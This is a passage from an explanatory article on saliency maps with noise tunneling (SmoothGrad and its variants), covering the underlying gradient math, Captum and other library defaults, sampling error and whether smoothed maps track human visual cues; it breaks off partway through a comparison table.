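# Saliency with noise tunneling: how averaging gradients over noisy copies works, and whether it tracks human visual cues

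## What does a gradient saliency map show?

A gradient saliency map shows how sensitive an image classifier's output is to small changes in each pixel of its input. Researchers use these maps to work out which parts of a photograph led a neural network to label it as it did. The maps tend to look grainy, so Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed in *SmoothGrad* to make many copies of the photograph, add random noise to each, and average the copies' saliency maps. The general procedure is now called noise tunneling, after the NoiseTunnel class in Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks.

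Vision scientists have since taken an interest in these noise-averaged maps. Nobody can differentiate a human decision with respect to a pixel, but if a network recognizes objects roughly as people do, a map of the pixels that matter to the network might suggest which pixels matter to people. Al-Ghetaa (2024) pursued this idea in a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, *Probing Human Visual Strategies Using Explainability Methods for Artificial Neural Networks*. Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, then compared twelve ways of making an attribution map, which gives each pixel a value for its importance to one decision of a model. Saliency with noise tunneling came first in their tests between networks, and it also agreed with human performance better than the method that came last. To judge whether it therefore tracks visual cues, the parts or features of an image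 that affect whether a person recognizes the object, we first need to know what a saliency map measures before anyone adds noise.

### The class score and its derivative

An image classifier takes in pixel values and computes a number, called the class score, for each category it has learned. The category with the highest score is the classifier's answer. A last step, the softmax, usually converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, but saliency maps normally use the score from before that step. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives the reason while discussing a related problem, generating images that a network scores highly. The probability of "dog" can rise merely because the scores of other categories fall. Likewise, if a saliency map used the probability, a pixel could rank high for "dog" only because changing it lowers the score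 for "cat".

Plain saliency is the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, ∂S/∂xᵢ, evaluated at a given image. It measures how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly and all the others stayed fixed. Computing it takes one forward pass to get the score and one backward pass to get the derivatives. The backward pass uses backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives for the network's weights during training. Here the weights stay fixed, and the algorithm continues back to the pixels. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, this yields 150,528 derivatives, one for each color channel of each pixel.

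A classifier that takes three grayscale pixels as input illustrates what these numbers mean. Each pixel ranges from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the score is S = 4x₁ − 3x₂ + 2x₃. An image with pixel values 0, 0.2 and 0.8 has a score of 1.0.

| Pixel | Value | Derivative | Absolute value | Value times derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −3 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |

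Brightening pixel 1 by 0.1 raises the score to 1.4, and brightening pixel 2 by the same amount lowers it to 0.7. Pixel 1 has the largest derivative in absolute value, and pixel 3 has the smallest. But pixel 1 is black and adds nothing to the current score of 1.0, while pixel 3 adds 1.6, so the products in the last column rank the pixels in the opposite order. The rankings differ because the derivative measures how the score would respond to a change in a pixel, while the product measures how much the pixel contributes to the current score.

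That product is itself an attribution method, called Input × Gradient. Smilkov and colleagues point out that it makes good sense for a linear model but can never highlight a pixel whose value is zero, so if a classifier correctly found a black ball on a white background, the map would not show the ball. Multiplying by the image can also copy the photograph's edges into a map that had none.

The toy model is unrealistic in that its derivatives are its weights, which are the same for every image. In a deep network, the score is a highly nonlinear function of the pixels, and the derivatives differ from image to image. Simonyan and colleagues justified using them anyway with a first-order Taylor expansion, in which the score is approximately linear close to a given image and the derivatives are the weights of that approximation. This is standard calculus, but it doesn't establish how far from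 the image the approximation holds, or whether anything important happens further away.

An input can matter a great deal and still have a small gradient if the score has saturated, meaning it has leveled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example S = 1 − e^(−5x), where x is the only input. As x goes from 0 to 1, the score climbs from 0 to about 0.993, so x accounts for the entire score, but the derivative at x = 1 is only about 0.034. The derivative can also be exactly zero. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) discusses the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, the most common nonlinear step in these networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Raising x from 0 to 2 takes the output from 0 to 1, yet the derivative at x = 2 is zero. The same could happen with a zebra's stripes. If the score for "zebra" has already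 leveled off, dimming one stripe slightly changes it little, although removing all the stripes might change the answer.

Integrated Gradients, the method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), addresses saturation by accumulating the derivative along a straight line from a baseline image, often a black one, to the actual image. The values add up to the difference in score between the two images, and in Sarpong and Commey's example the method recovers the full 0.993. These values depend on the choice of baseline. For S = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that a baseline of (0, 0) splits the credit evenly, while (1, 0) gives all of it to x₂.

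### From numbers to a picture

To turn a list of 150,528 signed numbers into a map, someone has to decide how to display it, and those decisions affect what a viewer concludes.

Each pixel of a color image has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value. If the three are 0.5, −0.8 and 0.1, the pixel gets 0.8. Adding them with their signs would give −0.2, and the pixel would look faint on the map even though the score is quite sensitive to it.

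The sign of a derivative shows whether brightening the pixel raises or lowers the score. This is informative when the object always has the same brightness relative to its surroundings, as with white handwritten digits on black. In ordinary photographs the sign is mostly uninformative, because a white ball on a dark background produces positive derivatives and a dark ball on a bright background produces negative ones. Smilkov and colleagues found that taking absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, the standard collection of labeled photographs, and suggested that this may explain why. Muzellec and colleagues also took absolute values before selecting the pixels to show to people, so their human evidence is based on maps without signs.

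Finally, a few pixels usually have far larger derivatives than the rest. If one derivative is a hundred times the typical size, and brightness runs evenly from zero to the maximum, a typical pixel appears at one percent brightness and the map looks almost entirely black. The usual remedy is to cap the values by lowering everything above the 99th percentile to that level. In a map of 224 by 224 pixels, this flattens about 500 of them and gives the other 49,700 or so the full range of brightness. Capping makes the map much easier to see, but it makes almost no difference to an experiment that keeps only the top-ranked pixels, because the order below the cap doesn't change. Taking absolute values does change the order, and in the three-pixel example it moves pixel 2 from last place to second.

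### Methods that change the backward pass, or do without it

The comparisons with people also include several methods other than saliency. Deconvolution, which came last in the ranking by Muzellec and colleagues, comes from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. It runs a network's operations in reverse to project activity in a chosen layer back onto the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is nearly the same as computing a gradient, but differs at the ReLU steps. There, ordinary backpropagation blocks the backward signal wherever the unit's input was negative on the forward pass, while Deconvolution blocks it wherever the backward signal is itself negative. Guided Backpropagation, introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), blocks it in both cases. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural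 Networks* (2016) compares these rules. Guided Backpropagation produces cleaner pictures than Deconvolution, but neither method returns the true derivative of the score.

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a coarse grid of learned features. It weights each feature by its average gradient, adds up the results, discards negative values and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. Because the grid is coarse, the map shows regions rather than individual pixels.

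Occlusion doesn't use gradients. Zeiler and Fergus slid a gray square across an image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In one photograph of a dog with a ball, the top label was "pomeranian" for most positions of the square and became "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face but not the ball. Occlusion measures the effect of a large change, so it can detect some features whose derivative is close to zero because of saturation. But a photograph with a gray square in it is an unusual input, and the change in output may be partly a response to the square itself rather than to the loss of what it covers.

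### The speckle

Plain saliency maps of photographs look like scattered bright dots, denser around the object than elsewhere. Smilkov and colleagues show a map for a gazelle and call its match with the regions a person would pick out "rough at best". Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* compares the plain maps for a bowl of soup and an octopus to the afterimages from looking at the sun.

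The dots carry information about where the object is. Simonyan and colleagues used the brightest 5 percent of pixels to sample the object's colors and the dimmest 30 percent to sample the background's. A segmentation algorithm then used these colors to outline the object. Boxes around the outlines had an error rate of 46.4 percent in the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge, which allowed five guesses per image. That is respectable for a network trained only on image labels; the winner, which was trained for localization, had an error rate of 29.9 percent. But much of the accuracy came from the segmentation step, and we can learn little from the result about the bright dots that fall outside the object.

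The dots scattered across the image may mark pixels that really are central to the network's decision, or they may be an artifact of using a derivative at a single point to measure importance, perhaps because the derivative fluctuates over changes too small to see. They are not measurement noise, since backpropagation computes the derivative exactly, up to rounding. The network's sensitivity to these changes is also real. Smilkov and colleagues note that other researchers had already used the few pixels with very large gradients to build adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people cannot see the difference but that a network misclassifies. The open question is whether a network that is sensitive to minute changes in a pixel relies on that pixel in any broader sense.

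Inspecting a saliency map cannot settle whether it is accurate, because nobody has an independent record of which pixels a large network relied on. Viewers may prefer a clean map of a dog photo to a speckled one only because it better matches their idea of what a dog looks like.

### Two meanings of saliency, and two standards for a map

The word "saliency" has two meanings that are easily confused. In vision science, a salient region is one that draws the human eye, and a separate line of research, the subject of *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019), trains networks to predict such regions. In the study of classifiers, saliency is the sensitivity of a model's score to changes in the input. A red balloon in the corner of a photograph may attract every viewer's gaze without affecting the score for "dog", while a patch of fur that nobody looks at may affect it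 strongly. Al-Ghetaa acknowledges that biological vision does not compute pixel gradients, but still likens a saliency map to foveation, the movement of the eyes to bring areas of interest into sharp view. The analogy is loose at best, because calculating a gradient doesn't involve an eye or a fixation.

A map can be judged by its faithfulness or its human alignment. Faithfulness is how well an attribution map reflects what the model relies on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) sets a strict standard, under which a map should identify all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Human alignment is how well the map agrees with the parts of the image that people use, as measured by their behavior, gaze or markings. Work on *explanation alignment*, for instance, computes the overlap between a saliency map and a human annotation.

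A saliency map can match human visual cues without being faithful to the model, or the reverse. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, a 2026 paper on medical images, discusses a set of brain scans in which tumor type can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumor. If a classifier used those parts, a map concentrated on the tumor would look right to a radiologist but misrepresent the classifier. *GLIMPSE* (2025) describes a model that correctly answered a question about a sports scene from the surface and lines of the court, where people attended to the players. A faithful map of that model should therefore score badly on human alignment.

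Choosing a network that behaves like people only partly closes the gap. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) had several pretrained networks predict people's ratings of how authentic images looked. Attribution maps from different architectures generally agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted the ratings about equally well. Their task was not object recognition and their methods did not include plain saliency, so the result calls for caution about the MAPS study but does not refute it. Still, it means that a better match between smoothed maps and people has at least two possible explanations. Smoothing may remove an artifact and expose cues that the network and people share, or it may shift the map toward the regions people favor, whether or not the network depends on them.

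## How does noise tunneling work, step by step?

Noise tunneling replaces the gradient at a single image with a summary of the gradients at many noisy copies of it, without changing the network. The user chooses how much noise to add, how many copies to make and how to combine the resulting maps. Developers have made these choices differently, so two programs called SmoothGrad can rank the same pixels differently.

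### The algorithm

The following steps smooth the plain saliency map of a photograph.

1. Choose the category whose score the map should explain. This is usually the network's answer for the original photograph.
2. Choose a noise level, σ, and a number of copies, n.
3. Make a copy of the photograph. For each color channel of each pixel, draw a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and add it to the pixel's value.
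4. Run the network forward on the noisy copy to get the class score, then backward to get the derivative of that score with respect to every pixel. Use the category from step 1 even if the noise has changed the network's answer.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, with fresh random numbers each time, until there are n maps.
6. Average the n maps pixel by pixel, keeping the signs.
7. Turn the average into a picture in the same way as a plain saliency map, for example by taking absolute values, keeping the largest of the three color channels and capping the brightest pixels.

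Smilkov and colleagues write the result of step 6 as a formula, which amounts to

M̂(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + ε₁) + M(x + ε₂) + … + M(x + εₙ)].

Here x is the original image, M(x) is its map of signed derivatives, and each ε is a new set of random numbers from step 3.

Averaging does not change the saliency map of a linear classifier. The earlier three-pixel example has derivatives of 4, −3 and 2 at every image, so the average over any number of noisy copies is also 4, −3 and 2. Averaging can change a map only if the derivatives vary from copy to copy.

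To show that the derivatives do vary in a real network, Smilkov and colleagues added a single set of random noise to a photograph in small steps and recorded the derivatives for one pixel at each step. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, too weak for a person to see. The network classified every image correctly, yet the derivatives for the pixel's red, green and blue values changed a great deal, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. They concluded that a local average of the gradient would be more meaningful than the gradient at any one point. Calculating that average exactly is impractical because the neighborhood of an image has as many dimensions as the image has pixel values, so the algorithm estimates it from random samples. The demonstration covers only one pixel of one photograph, so it shows that such fluctuations occur but not how common they are.

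### Three rules for combining the maps, and a fourth

Step 6 keeps the signs, so a pixel whose derivative is 3 on half of the copies and −3 on the other half gets a value of zero. Other rules for combining the maps give such a pixel a very different value. Suppose four noisy copies give these derivatives for three pixels.

| Pixel | Derivatives on the four copies | SmoothGrad (mean) | Absolute SmoothGrad (mean of absolute values) | SmoothGrad-Squared (mean of squares) | VarGrad (variance) |
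|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 7 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 12.25 | 9.19 |

SmoothGrad ranks pixel A first because A's derivatives all have the same sign. Absolute SmoothGrad ranks pixel B first because B's derivative is always fairly large and its sign no longer matters. SmoothGrad-Squared ranks pixel C first because squaring heavily weights a single large value. VarGrad also ranks C first, but it gives A a value of zero because A's derivative never changes. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which for pixel C is 12.25 − 1.75², or about 9.19.

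Taking absolute values in step 7 doesn't turn SmoothGrad into Absolute SmoothGrad, because the positive and negative derivatives of pixel B have already canceled to zero by then.

Of these rules, only SmoothGrad appears in the 2017 paper. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) defined VarGrad in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* and thanked a colleague, Jaime Smith, for the idea. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call SmoothGrad-Squared an "unpublished variant" and point out that it was the default in the open-source code for SmoothGrad. That code is now the *Saliency Library* from PAIR, a research group at Google, and its smoothing function still squares the gradients by default, through an option called `magnitude`. A researcher who cites the 2017 formula but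 runs this code with its default settings therefore computes something different. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020), in *Captum*, which introduced the library of that name, mistakenly credit all three of the library's combination rules to Smilkov and colleagues, and later papers could easily copy the mistake.

The procedure also works with attribution methods other than plain saliency. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) defines SmoothGrad and VarGrad for an arbitrary method, so the M in the formula can also stand for Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation. Smilkov and colleagues tried both and found the smoothed maps more coherent than the originals. But smoothing doesn't correct flaws in the underlying method. For example, averaging fifty Guided Backpropagation maps still doesn't give the true derivative of the score.

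### What Smilkov and colleagues tested

Smilkov and colleagues used Inception v3, a large classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and a small network from a TensorFlow tutorial, trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits.

They expressed the noise level as a share of the range of pixel values, σ/(x_max − x_min). If pixels run from 0 to 255, a noise level of 10 percent means a standard deviation of 25.5. For five photographs of gazelles, they compared maps made at different noise levels with 50 copies each, and judged that 10 to 20 percent best balanced sharpness with preserving the structure of the image. The best level varied between images. They ran a similar comparison on five digits with 100 copies each. They also varied the number of copies at 10 percent noise, and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies.

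Next, they compared SmoothGrad with plain saliency, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They first judged visual coherence, meaning that the highlights fall on the object and not on the background. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad consistently more coherent than plain saliency and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation produced the sharpest maps but was prone to failure, especially on images with a uniform background. SmoothGrad helped most on those images. They had no firm explanation for this, but suggested that noise might affect the network's sensitivity to some textures more than others.

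The second criterion was how well a method separated two objects in the same image. For an image containing a dog and a cat, for example, they computed a map for each category, scaled both maps from 0 to 1, and subtracted the cat map from the dog map. A good method should leave positive values on the dog and negative values on the cat. SmoothGrad looked best on the examples they show, and Guided Backpropagation looked worst.

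The final experiment also added noise during training, an old technique for preventing a network from fitting its training data too closely. Smilkov and colleagues compared all four combinations of training with or without noise and computing the map with or without noise. Training with noise made the maps cleaner even when they were not smoothed afterwards, and doing both gave the most coherent maps. Smoothing changes only the map, but training with noise produces a different network, which may rely on different features. The cleaner maps may accurately reflect a network that has become less sensitive to small changes.

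All of these comparisons were qualitative. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps themselves, without recruiting participants, and they describe quantitative evaluation of such maps as an unsolved problem. Their recommendations are still the usual starting point for choosing settings, but the noise level of 10 to 20 percent comes from their impressions of a few pictures, mostly from a single ImageNet network.

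The coherence criterion also calls for some caution, because it rewards human alignment and would penalize a faithful map of a network that relies on the background. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) also shows that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces images strikingly similar to some saliency maps. In a study of human alignment, choosing a noise level because the maps look right may build in some of the agreement with people that the study is meant to measure.

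### Captum's NoiseTunnel

In Captum, the user creates an attribution object and wraps `NoiseTunnel` around it. `NoiseTunnel(Saliency(model)).attribute(image, target=k)` produces a smoothed saliency map for category k. The wrapper has the following settings.

| Setting | Default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| `nt_type` | `smoothgrad` | The combination rule; the alternatives are `smoothgrad_sq` and `vargrad` |
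| `nt_samples` | 5 | The number of noisy copies of each image |
| `nt_samples_batch_size` | None | How many copies to process at once; None means all of them |
| `stdevs` | 1.0 | The standard deviation of the noise, in the units of the input |
| `draw_baseline_from_distrib` | False | Whether to pick baselines at random, for methods that need a baseline |

The batch size affects memory use but not the quantity Captum estimates. With 50 copies and a batch size of 8, Captum processes six batches of eight and then the remaining two, and divides the total by 50. The default number of copies matters much more, because it is five, and Smilkov and colleagues saw little further improvement only after 50.

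The meaning of a noise setting of 1.0 depends on how the user has scaled the image. Networks trained on ImageNet usually take normalized inputs, which are made by subtracting each color channel's average across the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the usual standard deviations are 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 after normalization therefore equals 22 to 23 percent of the original pixel range, or about 57 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

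*Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the normalized range as −2.12 to 2.64, which would make Captum's default 21 percent of the range. The figure differs slightly because the lowest value comes from the red channel and the highest from the blue, so the combined range is slightly wider than that of any one channel. By either calculation, the default is a little above the 10 to 20 percent that Smilkov and colleagues recommended. To stay within that recommendation on normalized inputs, a user would set `stdevs` to between about 0.44 and 0.89.

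With other scalings, Captum's default standard deviation of 1.0 can be far too large or too small. If pixels run from 0 to 1, it is 100 percent of the range, and the noise hides most of the photograph. If they run from −1 to 1, as in PAIR's example notebook, it is 50 percent. If they run from 0 to 255, it is 0.4 percent, which would barely smooth the map. If a paper reports "Captum defaults" but not how it scaled its images, readers can't tell how much noise it used.

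Captum also adds the noise without clipping the result, so some pixels end up darker than black or brighter than white. Zhou and colleagues tested SmoothGrad at a noise level of 20 percent on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 50 noisy copies of each, and found that 12.62 percent of the pixel values fell outside the valid range. Every photograph had some of these values. Lowering the noise level reduces the share but cannot eliminate it. Half of the random numbers are negative, so a completely black pixel leaves the range on about half of the copies at any noise level.

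### Signed or absolute gradients

Captum's `Saliency` class, which `NoiseTunnel` wraps, returns the absolute value of each derivative unless the user turns off its `abs` option. `NoiseTunnel` then averages these absolute values. The standard way to compute noise-tunneled saliency in Captum therefore gives Absolute SmoothGrad, even though the setting is named `smoothgrad` and the documentation refers to the 2017 paper.

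For pixel B in the table above, the 2017 formula gives 0 and Captum's default gives 3. This default doesn't affect SmoothGrad-Squared, since squaring removes the sign anyway, but it changes VarGrad because Captum computes the variance of the absolute values. Pixel B's four values all become 3, so its variance falls from 9 to 0.

Passing `abs=False` to `NoiseTunnel` restores the original formula, because `NoiseTunnel` passes extra settings to the method it wraps. The user can then take the absolute value of the average. With the default settings, this last step has no effect because the average contains no negative numbers.

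Muzellec and colleagues took absolute values before selecting pixels to show to people, but that alone does not show whether the maps still had their signs when they were averaged. If a study runs Captum's `Saliency` through `NoiseTunnel` without changing `abs`, a good result is evidence for Absolute SmoothGrad. The canceling of positive and negative fluctuations cannot explain that result, because the signs are removed before averaging.

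Other libraries also differ in their defaults and in how they combine gradients. PAIR's library defaults to 25 copies and a noise level of 15 percent. MONAI, a library for medical imaging, uses the same two numbers but adds up the squared gradients and takes the square root of the sum. The square root changes the brightness of the picture but not the order of the values. Xplique defaults to 50 copies and a noise setting of 0.2. innsight, an R package, also defaults to 50 copies and takes the mean of the signed gradients, as in the original formula. Reproducing a smoothed map requires knowing the combination rule, the treatment of signs, the number of copies, the noise level and the scaling of the input, because the name "SmoothGrad" doesn't reliably specify any of them.

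### Computing cost

Noise tunneling repeats the forward and backward passes of plain saliency for each noisy copy, so 50 copies take about 50 times as much computation. A graphics processor can handle many copies at once, which saves time but requires more memory.

Timings from Kokhlikyan and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how long noise tunneling takes. They ran Integrated Gradients with 2,990 steps on one 224-by-224-pixel image, using VGG19, an older and fairly heavy image classifier. The run took 41.62 seconds on one graphics processor, or about 14 milliseconds per step. Each step requires a gradient, as does each noisy copy, so at that speed 50 copies would take about 0.7 seconds, and 1,000 images with 50 copies each would take about 12 minutes. Using eight processors reduced the original run to 15.06 seconds, a speedup of 2.8.

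Computation grows quickly when the wrapped method already needs many gradients. PAIR's example notebook computes Integrated Gradients with 25 steps, and the library's default is 25 noisy copies, so one smoothed map takes 625 gradients. Hooker and colleagues used 25 steps and 15 copies, or 375 gradients per image. Their experiment required maps for every image in the training and test sets of three datasets. For plain saliency on a few hundred images, there is little reason to save computation by using only five copies.

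### Sampling error

Because the noise is random, two runs with the same settings give different maps, but averaging more copies shrinks the difference. If a pixel's derivative has a standard deviation of s across noisy copies, the average of n copies has a standard error of s/√n. Going from 5 copies to 50 divides the error by √10, or about 3.2, and halving the error takes four times as many copies.

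Suppose a pixel's derivative averages 1 over all possible noise and has a standard deviation of 3. With 5 copies, the standard error is 1.34, larger than the value we are estimating. If the errors are roughly normal, the average will have the wrong sign about 23 percent of the time. With 50 copies, the standard error falls to 0.42 and the sign is wrong about 1 percent of the time. In an experiment that keeps the highest-ranked pixels and hides the rest, errors of this size can change whether a pixel near the cutoff is visible, so two runs with Captum's default of five copies may keep noticeably different pixels.

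*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) derives an error limit that shrinks at the same rate. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. If a pixel's derivative always lies between −1 and 1, then with 95 percent probability the average of 50 copies is within 0.38 of its expected value. For 5 copies the limit is 1.21, which is nearly useless for a number that cannot exceed 1. The actual error is usually smaller than these worst-case limits. In a real network, the possible range of the derivative depends on the size of the network's weights, so the number of copies that is enough for one network may be too few for another.

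Binder and colleagues also measured convergence. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they computed two averages from separate sets of random noise, using 25, 50 and 100 copies, and measured the distance between the two averages. Anyone who uses noise tunneling can run the same test on their own images, and the result is a better guide to how many copies are needed than a rule taken from another network.

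The formula also explains why the maps seem to stop improving at around 50 copies. Going from 5 copies to 50 takes 45 more gradients and removes 68 percent of the error. Another 50 gradients, for a total of 100, remove only 29 percent of the remaining error, which may be hard to see. Later observations agree with those of Smilkov and colleagues, although they too rely on looking at examples. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) shows a photograph of a dog for which the map is reasonable at 50 copies, and Zhou and colleagues found that a map from VGG16, a close relative of VGG19, stabilized at between 50 and 70 copies.

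A map can still be speckled even when adding more copies no longer changes it much. In Zhou and colleagues' dog example, some speckle remained around the animal's outline at 100 copies, and details of the face were still hard to make out. They attribute this to noisy pixel values that fall outside the valid range. They report that 12.62 percent of the values do so, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the visible speckle those values cause. Whatever the cause, adding more copies only brings the map closer to the average over all possible noise, which depends on the network and on σ.

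## What does averaging over noise do to the gradient?

Averaging the signed gradient over noisy copies of an image gives the exact gradient of the smoothed score, which is the class score averaged over the same noise. SmoothGrad therefore suppresses rapid fluctuations in the score and keeps trends that persist over the range of the noise. This holds only for the signed average. The absolute, squared and variance versions also respond to how much the gradient fluctuates.

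### Why the gradient jumps

Most image classifiers contain ReLU units, which are off for negative inputs and on for positive ones. A network of such units is piecewise linear, so the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels stays constant until a unit switches on or off, and then it jumps. A large network has so many units that an invisible change to a photograph can switch some of them, which would explain why one pixel's derivative swung so widely in the plot by Smilkov and colleagues. They add that there is no reason to expect ordinary training to make derivatives vary smoothly.

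Depth makes the problem worse. A pixel's derivative is a sum over the paths from that pixel to the output, and a path contributes only if every unit along it is on. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) calculated how many paths two inputs share in a network with random weights. They assumed that each input turns on half of the units in every layer, and that a quarter of the units are on for both. Half of the units that are on for the first input are therefore on for the second, so each layer halves the share of common paths. After L layers, the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2^L, which is about 0.001 for ten layers.

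To show the effect, they built networks with a single number as input and 200 units in each hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, so neighboring values were similar. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next. In residual networks, whose blocks add their output to their input, neighboring gradients stayed much more similar. With suitable rescaling between layers, the correlation between gradients fell only in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of layers.

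These results apply to networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the shattering to decrease as a network learns. Two copies of a photograph that differ by faint noise also share far more than a quarter of their units, so their gradients should be much more alike than the formula suggests. The theory provides a plausible mechanism for the fluctuations, but it doesn't predict their size in a trained classifier.

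### Noise from training

Gradients also vary between networks that differ only by chance. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained sets of 30 networks with the same design and data but different random starting weights and training order. For each image, they averaged the 30 saliency maps and divided the size of the average by the size of the standard deviation. This signal-to-noise ratio was between 0.44 and 0.59 for plain gradients across three architectures and two sets of small photographs, so the part of the map that differed between networks was about twice as large as the part the networks shared.

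SmoothGrad helped only a little. When Woerl and colleagues applied it on top of Integrated Gradients, they got ratios between 0.47 and 0.88, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for Integrated Gradients alone. Smoothing raised the ratio for all three architectures on one dataset but for none on the other, although the team tested the two methods on different subsets of images. Averaging maps from separately trained networks raises the ratio much more, by a factor of about 5.5, but it requires training 30 networks.

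Ye (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, proves that smoothing can make a map more stable against randomness in training, and that stronger smoothing moves the map further from the plain gradient. The proof is compatible with the modest gains above. Every noisy copy passes through the same network, so if one network happened to learn to recognize dogs by their ears and another by their noses, no amount of input noise will make their maps agree. A researcher who uses one network to study human vision may therefore get a clean map that partly reflects the randomness of a single training run.

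### The gradient of the smoothed score

Let S(x) be the network's class score for image x. The smoothed score, S_σ(x), is the average of S(x + ε) over all possible draws of the noise ε, where x + ε is a noisy copy of the image.

To find the derivative of the smoothed score for one pixel, brighten that pixel by a small amount h in the original image. The noise doesn't depend on the image, so the pixel also becomes brighter by h in every noisy copy. The change in the average score is therefore the average of the changes in the individual scores. Dividing by h and letting h shrink to zero gives

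∂S_σ(x)/∂xᵢ = average over ε of ∂S(x + ε)/∂xᵢ.

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) prove the identity in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, and Sarpong and Commey add the condition that the gradient must not grow too fast far from the image. The score must also be continuous. If it jumped from 0 to 1 at some brightness, its derivative would be zero on both sides, and the average gradient would miss the jump. ReLU networks are continuous, and Gaussian noise has zero probability of landing on their kinks, so the identity holds for them.

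Averaging over noise turns the jump in a ReLU unit's derivative into a gradual rise. The derivative of ReLU(x) is 0 below zero and 1 above it, so its average is the share of noisy copies in which the unit is on. That share is 50 percent at x = 0, 84 percent at one standard deviation above zero and 16 percent at one below. In a whole network, the plain gradient includes only the paths that are on for the original input, while the smoothed gradient weights each path by the share of noisy copies in which it is on.

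Smoothing helps much less with saturation. In the earlier example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a derivative of zero at x = 2. If x ranges from 0 to 2, noise at 20 percent of the range has a standard deviation of 0.4, and about 0.6 percent of noisy copies fall below 1, where the derivative is 1. The smoothed derivative is therefore only about 0.006.

### Nearby images, not neighboring pixels

SmoothGrad averages the derivative for each pixel over many noisy copies of the image. The resulting maps look blurred, and people sometimes describe the method as blurring the saliency map. But a blur replaces each pixel's value with a weighted average of its neighbors' values, and SmoothGrad never combines the derivatives of different pixels.

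For the three-pixel linear classifier with derivatives 4, −3 and 2, SmoothGrad leaves the middle pixel's value at −3, whereas a blur that weighted all three pixels equally would change it to 1.

The confusion probably comes from the word "convolution", which applies both to smoothing a function with Gaussian noise and to Gaussian blur. But a blur works along the picture's height and width, while SmoothGrad works in the space of possible images, which has 150,528 dimensions for a color image of 224 by 224 pixels. Wang and colleagues note that the operation reduces to ordinary Gaussian blur only if the input has two dimensions. Smilkov and colleagues mention making neighboring derivatives more similar, but as a possible penalty during training, which they leave to future work.

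### A worked example

Suppose the score depends on one pixel, with brightness x between 0 and 1, through the function

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(300x).

The first term is a steady trend that raises the score by 1 as the pixel goes from black to white. The second is a tiny ripple that never changes the score by more than 0.01 in either direction. On a graph the function would look almost like a straight line. Its derivative looks nothing like a constant:

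f′(x) = 1 + 3 cos(300x).

The derivative swings between −2 and 4 and is negative over about 39 percent of the range. At those brightness levels, plain saliency indicates that brightening the pixel lowers the score. That is true for a very small change, but one full cycle of the ripple spans a brightness change of 0.021, or about five of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

Adding Gaussian noise ε with σ = 0.01 to x shifts the angle inside the cosine by 300ε, which has a standard deviation of 3 radians, almost half a cycle. The noisy copies therefore spread across the whole ripple, and averaging their derivatives nearly cancels it. For a cosine of frequency k, Gaussian averaging multiplies the amplitude by exp(−k²σ²/2). Here that factor is exp(−4.5), or about 0.011, so the swing of 3 shrinks to about 0.033. SmoothGrad gives 1 + 0.033 cos(300x), which is within about 3 percent of the trend.

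A second pixel with the same ripple but no trend, g(x) = 0.01 sin(300x), shows how well each combination rule separates the two.

| Rule | Trend and ripple | Ripple only |
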